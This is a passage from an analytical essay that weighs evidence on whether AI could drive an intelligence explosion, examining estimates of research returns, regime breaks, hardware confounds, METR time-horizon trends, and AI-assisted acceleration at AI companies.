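Researchers also move towards fields that look promising, so recent progress affects the amount of research, as well as the reverse. Erdil and colleagues warn that this could bias their chess estimate in either direction. A new paradigm that attracts many researchers would make the problem worse.

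### Two regimes in one average

A longer record reduces the risk of judging a paradigm by its best years, but it is more likely to contain two paradigms. Suppose r is 1.8 while cumulative research doubles five times, so software doubles nine times. A new regime then begins with r at 0.6, and software doubles only three times over the next five doublings of research. Over the whole record, software has doubled 12 times and research 10 times, so the estimate is 1.2, which was not the value of r in either regime.

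The pooled estimate is wrong even about whether doublings get faster or slower. With β at 1, an r of 1.2 implies that each doubling after full automation takes 13% less time than the last, but in the current regime each would take 32% more. If the regimes had come in the opposite order, the estimate would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take 43% less time than the last.

More data corrects the estimate only slowly. After five further doublings of research with r at 0.6, the pooled estimate falls to 1.0. An observer might conclude that returns are declining smoothly, even though r has been constant since the switch.

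The chess record contains a break of this kind. In 2020 Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network, and its efficiency jumped. Erdil and colleagues treat the jump as an unusually large random shock and fit one λ and one β to the years on both sides of it. Their estimate of 0.83 may therefore be an average of two different values. When they tested the model by fitting it to the earlier part of the record and predicting the rest, they included the jump in the earlier part. Without the jump, which a forecaster in 2019 would not have had in the data, the model predicted only small, regular steps.

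### Gains that came from bigger computers

The language-model record spans a larger break, the move from the LSTM to the Transformer. Computing power also grew very fast during the years the record covers, and part of the measured efficiency growth may have come from the hardware.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer's prediction error fell faster than the LSTM's as computation increased. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer to reach a moderate level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. Later changes to the Transformer gave almost the same gain at every scale. At small scale, these changes and the switch from the LSTM together gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

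When the results are extrapolated to 2023 levels of computation, two changes account for 88% of the total efficiency gain, counted in doublings. One is the Transformer, and the other is a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which gave a 3.7-fold gain. Both improve efficiency more at larger scales, so measured efficiency kept rising as companies bought more hardware, even when researchers found nothing new. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that attributing this entire rise to research overestimates r for a world with fixed hardware.

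The figures also allow a rough separation of the two regimes. At the 2023 scale, the Transformer's 352-fold advantage over the LSTM was available as soon as the Transformer was invented. The later improvements that Gundlach and colleagues include in their total add only about tenfold over the following six years, a doubling every 22 months. The r of 1.9 is based on an average estimate of a doubling about every eight months. If research input grew at the same pace throughout, r within the Transformer period would be about 0.7.

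However, that total leaves out improvements in training data and in how text is split into units, because Gundlach and colleagues consider the published estimates too uncertain. Including those estimates, at most threefold for data and about 1.7-fold for splitting text, would bring r to slightly above 1. A larger gain from mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text, would have a similar effect. Gundlach and colleagues count that gain as twofold, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites an estimate of sevenfold at about the 2023 scale. So even if the rest of this calculation is right, the record is not enough to determine whether returns within the present regime are above or below 1.

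The extrapolation also spans about five orders of magnitude, from the largest LSTM experiments to the 2023 scale. The final runs took three days on eight older graphics processors. Changing the difference between the two scaling trends by 25% changes the total gain from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold. In every variant, though, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress.

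Estimates of r also depend on the choice of baseline. In one projection by Gundlach and colleagues, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year relative to the LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary modern Transformer. Dividing these growth rates by the growth of research input would give a substantial r with the LSTM as the baseline and zero with the Transformer.

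Forethought estimates that holding computation at a fixed, fairly low level would have lengthened the doubling time for efficiency from about 7 months to about 13. The estimate uses figures from an earlier version of the experiments, and most of the remaining progress comes from the Transformer. It suggests that progress with fixed hardware would be slower than in the past, but Forethought argues that it could also be faster. If each scale of computation makes a different set of improvements worth finding, an explosion that began with far larger computers than today's might start with a fresh supply of improvements. In that case, a new scale of computation could begin a new regime even without a new paradigm, and past values of r would be of little use in predicting it.

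### Why the estimates may be too low

These estimates rely on measures of software progress that leave out most of what companies do to a model after its initial training. Epoch AI lists estimated gains of 5-fold to 30-fold for individual improvements of this kind, and about tenfold for the first models trained to reason. When it includes these improvements, its best guess for software progress is tenfold a year (80% interval 2-fold to 50-fold), compared with threefold in earlier estimates.

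Epoch AI writes that this correction should raise r several-fold. The increase is smaller in the formula that divides growth rates, because growing tenfold a year means only 2.1 times as many doublings as growing threefold. The estimate from OpenAI's inputs rises from 0.96 to 2.0, and the estimate for language models from paper counts rises from 1.9 to 4.0. Dividing by three for fixed hardware then gives 0.7 and 1.3, which are on opposite sides of the threshold. Epoch AI also notes that progress may have sped up recently. If so, it would be wrong to apply the tenfold rate to the whole record.

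Gains in ability are harder to include. Chan and colleagues, like Tadepalli, doubt that more researchers can replace better ones. If they can't, r would be higher, and Forethought's adjustments include a factor for this. Ho and Whitfill point out that the argument can also imply a lower r, because if the output of research is intelligence itself, that output has plausibly grown much more slowly than training efficiency.

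The cost of running models also matters because it limits how many automated researchers a company can afford. The price of a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though cheaper hardware explains part of this. Chan and colleagues note that existing estimates of r use the efficiency of training models rather than running them, and that nobody knows whether the two have similar returns.

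Eth and Davidson used evidence of this sort to argue that an explosion is more likely than not to be possible. Epoch AI has weighed the faster progress against the role of growing hardware, and now thinks an explosion is less likely than before, though still possible. The role of hardware seems more important than the faster progress for forecasting an explosion with fixed hardware, because it affects whether the historical record measures the right quantity.

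### Experiments that would help

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have got most of what they can from the existing data and should now run experiments. They propose three kinds:

- Train models with old and new methods on old and new data, to find out how much progress comes from data alone.
- Give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how many improvements they find.
- Test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

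The second would be most relevant to fixed hardware. If teams with a tenth of the computation found nearly as many useful improvements, dividing by three would be too large a reduction. The third is the hardest to do well, because testing a method at the largest scale requires a training run that only a few companies can afford.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic. It argues that any experiment in the next year or two would take place before AI systems can do all AI research, so it would measure diminishing returns that might not apply after full automation. This is a fair objection to experiments that use today's AI systems as the researchers, but it has less force against experiments that measure how much past progress came from data or growing hardware, since those would correct the historical estimates whatever happens later.

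Results so far cover only part of this list. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are the closest to the third proposal. In 2026 Epoch AI was still calling for larger versions of these experiments, tests of what happens when researchers are short of computation, and measurements of progress after initial training. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. These figures would replace the guess of two thirds.

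None of the three proposals is designed to detect a change of regime. To detect one, researchers would need to rerun each year's methods at several fixed amounts of computation. This would replace the single average growth rate with a dated series, from which they could estimate r separately for each paradigm. The chess record suggests that a series this detailed would give a standard error of 0.15, which is small enough to easily distinguish an r of 1.8 from one of 0.6, but not 0.83 from 1.

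## Extrapolating the faster capability trend since 2024

The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Among models released since the start of 2024, it doubled about every three months. Forecasts based on the faster rate predict that AI systems will complete months-long research projects within a few years. That rate comes from less than two years of data, so these forecasts have the same problem as estimates of r from young paradigms.

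### What a time horizon measures

METR gives AI systems a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. For each system, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeds at a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

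The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. The AI usually works for much less time than the horizon. METR times professionals who are new to the project, so someone who already knew the code might need far less time.

METR reported the seven-month doubling time in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and said that between one and four doublings a year were plausible. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its task set, increasing the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table shows the doubling times before and after this change, and the two-year growth each implies.

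| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in 24 months, old tasks | Growth in 24 months, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 13-fold | 13-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 21-fold | 48-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 105-fold | 300-fold |

Over 24 months, doubling every seven months gives about 11-fold growth, and doubling every three months gives about 256-fold. The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2024, METR's revision of its task set almost tripled the two-year forecast, although about two thirds of the new tasks came from the old set. METR also re-estimated fewer models, and it gives no confidence interval for the 89-day doubling time.

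### Months-long projects by mid-2028

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks. Two years of seven-month doublings would raise this to 57 hours, about a week and a half of full-time work. Three-month doublings would raise it to nearly 1,400 hours, or about eight months of work.

Uncertainty about the starting point matters much less than uncertainty about the doubling time. Starting from the top of METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5, which is 2.3 times the central estimate, would bring the faster forecast forward by less than four months. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes.

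Chan and colleagues extrapolate the three-month doubling trend and conclude that by mid-2028 AI systems will complete tasks that take human experts several months. This is cautious compared with a direct calculation from Opus 4.5's time horizon, which would reach three months of work in mid-2027 and about three and a half years by mid-2028. If the horizon instead doubled every seven months, it would be only about three weeks in mid-2028 and would reach three months in autumn 2029. The horizon is the task length at which a system has a 50% chance of success, so reliable completion would come later.

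The forecast goes far beyond what METR can measure. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Since May 2026, it has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and a three-month project is about 30 times as long. METR (2026) points out that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long work involves other people. None of the tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person, so it is unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a job alone or would need a manager's feedback.

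The record also can't show when growth will slow. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. But an S-shaped curve looks exponential early on, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of where it levels off.

### One line or two

Epoch AI tested for a break in a different series, its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. It fitted two straight lines, joined at a break, to the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 break dates and kept the one with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. Before that date the index rose by 8.3 points a year, and after it by 15.5 points a year.

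Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using AIC and BIC, two scores that penalise extra parameters. Two lines scored better on both, and did so in 90% of random resamples of the 17 points on AIC and about 80% on BIC. This is fairly good evidence of acceleration, although searching thousands of dates gives the two-line model more freedom than the penalties allow for. The size and date of the change are less certain. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024. A similar test on METR's older data found a 40% speed-up in October 2024, much smaller than the change from doubling every seven months to every three.

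Unlike that test, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared two lines with smooth curves. For the Capabilities Index, METR's horizons, a mathematics index and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems), it fitted eight trend shapes to the earlier data and checked their predictions against the later data. The first three measures showed acceleration. Across those three, separate lines for models trained to reason and for other models predicted best, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well. The data therefore support a speed-up but do not show whether returns or growth rates changed abruptly or smoothly.

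An update using data up to September 2026 makes a switch look more likely. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had improved in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. If progress had been accelerating smoothly, the line should have kept curving upwards. The reasoning line also starts almost 5 points above the non-reasoning line, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. This jump may explain why the earlier test put the break five months before the first reasoning models came out. The test fitted two lines that had to meet, so it could approximate a jump only if the steeper line began before it.

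### A seven-month record of research tasks

OpenAI has a much shorter record of work that its own researchers hand to AI agents. Of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 23% unaided in March and 46% in October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the share rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

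These four percentages allow a rough comparison with METR's trend. In a curve like METR's, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success (the logarithm of successes divided by failures) by a fixed amount. Comparing the two groups of tasks gives an amount of 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October. Over the seven months, the log-odds rose by 1.05 for the shorter tasks and 1.28 for the longer ones. The task length at a given success rate therefore went through 1.5 to 2.8 doublings, or one every 2.5 to 4.6 months.

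OpenAI's agents are improving at close to the rate of METR's recent trend, but their level is much lower. In October, they would have reached 50% success on tasks of a little over two hours. METR's trend, continued from Opus 4.5, gives about 60 hours for the same month. At three months per doubling, closing that gap would take well over a year, which would move the date for three-month projects from mid-2027 to autumn 2028. The two success rates are not strictly comparable, since OpenAI counts only work finished without human help, but real research seems to be much harder for AI systems than METR's tidy tasks.

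Seven months is too short a period to extrapolate from confidently. By May 2027, the share for the shorter tasks would be 92% if it doubled again, 69% if it rose by the same number of percentage points, and 71% if the log-odds rose by the same amount. The mix of tasks may also have changed. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models, so giving them more monitoring tasks would raise the average even if the agents stayed the same. In an earlier report in the series, OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such figures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

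### Four explanations with different forecasts

The speed-up could come from a new paradigm with many easy gains, higher spending, AI systems that already speed up research, or a change in what the benchmarks measure. The table gives an illustrative forecast for each, starting from three-month doublings.

| Explanation | What should happen over the next two years | Growth in time horizon over 24 months |
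|---|---|---|
| Easy gains in a new paradigm | Progress slows when the gains run out | 52-fold if the old rate returns after a year |
| Higher spending | Progress speeds up or slows down with budgets | 11-fold to 256-fold |
| AI speeding up research | Doubling times keep shrinking | About 40,000-fold if each is 10% shorter than the last |
| A change in measurement | Tasks chosen in advance show little speed-up | About 11-fold on those tasks |

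Training models to reason is the obvious candidate for the new paradigm. Companies started with very little computation for this kind of training, so they could increase it much faster than their total computation. Once it takes up a large share of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate, which fits this account because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and reasoning training has mostly not covered those conditions. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

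The gains show little sign of running out so far. Epoch AI's trend line was still straight in June 2026, when the latest record-setting model in its data came out. But progress within a paradigm might slow without warning, and a new paradigm could arrive before it does. Lu and colleagues count three paradigms in 14 years. If new ones arrive at random at that rate, the chance of one within two years is about 35%, and it would be higher under a narrower definition of a paradigm.

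AI companies' revenue has also grown quickly, which pays for more computation. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the revenue growth of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total growth accelerates as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company speeds up. A benchmark average can accelerate in the same way when fast-improving skills come to account for most of it.

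AI assistance cannot explain much of the 2024 break, since AI systems still wrote very little of Anthropic's code in January 2025. The evidence for their influence is more recent. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

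Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR's judgment about compute weakens the spending explanation for Anthropic's recent progress, but it provides little evidence about the 2024 break or about spending on staff and experiments.

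The doubling may overstate progress at the frontier. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's best model was three points behind the leader in September 2025 and slightly ahead of all other models in June 2026, so about a fifth of Anthropic's gain came from catching up.

A separate argument starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, researchers' output has at least doubled. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away. That conclusion relies on about one year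 of faster progress.

A measurement artefact is the hardest explanation to rule out. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that METR's series and Epoch AI's index may share one, in which case their agreement is weak evidence. A point on the index has no natural meaning, and companies train models on tasks similar to those in benchmarks. OpenAI's figures are some evidence that the trend is not purely an artefact, because they come from tasks that researchers needed done, but they too cover mostly technical work.

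Reasoning training and the spending behind it probably caused most of the 2024 acceleration, and AI assistance has probably contributed more since late 2025. If so, only about the last year of the record is evidence of a feedback loop, and a forecaster who treats everything since 2024 as one trend is averaging two periods with different causes.

### A faster trend is not a higher r

None of these series measures r, because none records research input. Suppose the software level used to double every 8 months while cumulative research doubled every 12, so r was 12/8, or 1.5. Progress then speeds up until the software level doubles every 4 months.

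| New doubling time of cumulative research | New r |
|---|---|
| 9 months | 2.25 |
| 6 months | 1.5 |
| 4 months | 1.0 |

The same speed-up is compatible with a rise in r, no change, or a fall to the threshold. The calculation also ignores hardware, even though larger training runs improve time horizons and benchmark scores, as better software does. Nobody knows how many doublings of the software level correspond to one doubling of the time horizon.

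Estimating r on both sides of the break would take the kind of company data that Chan and colleagues want governments to collect. METR staff saw Anthropic's internal data on headcount and training compute, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence they found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.
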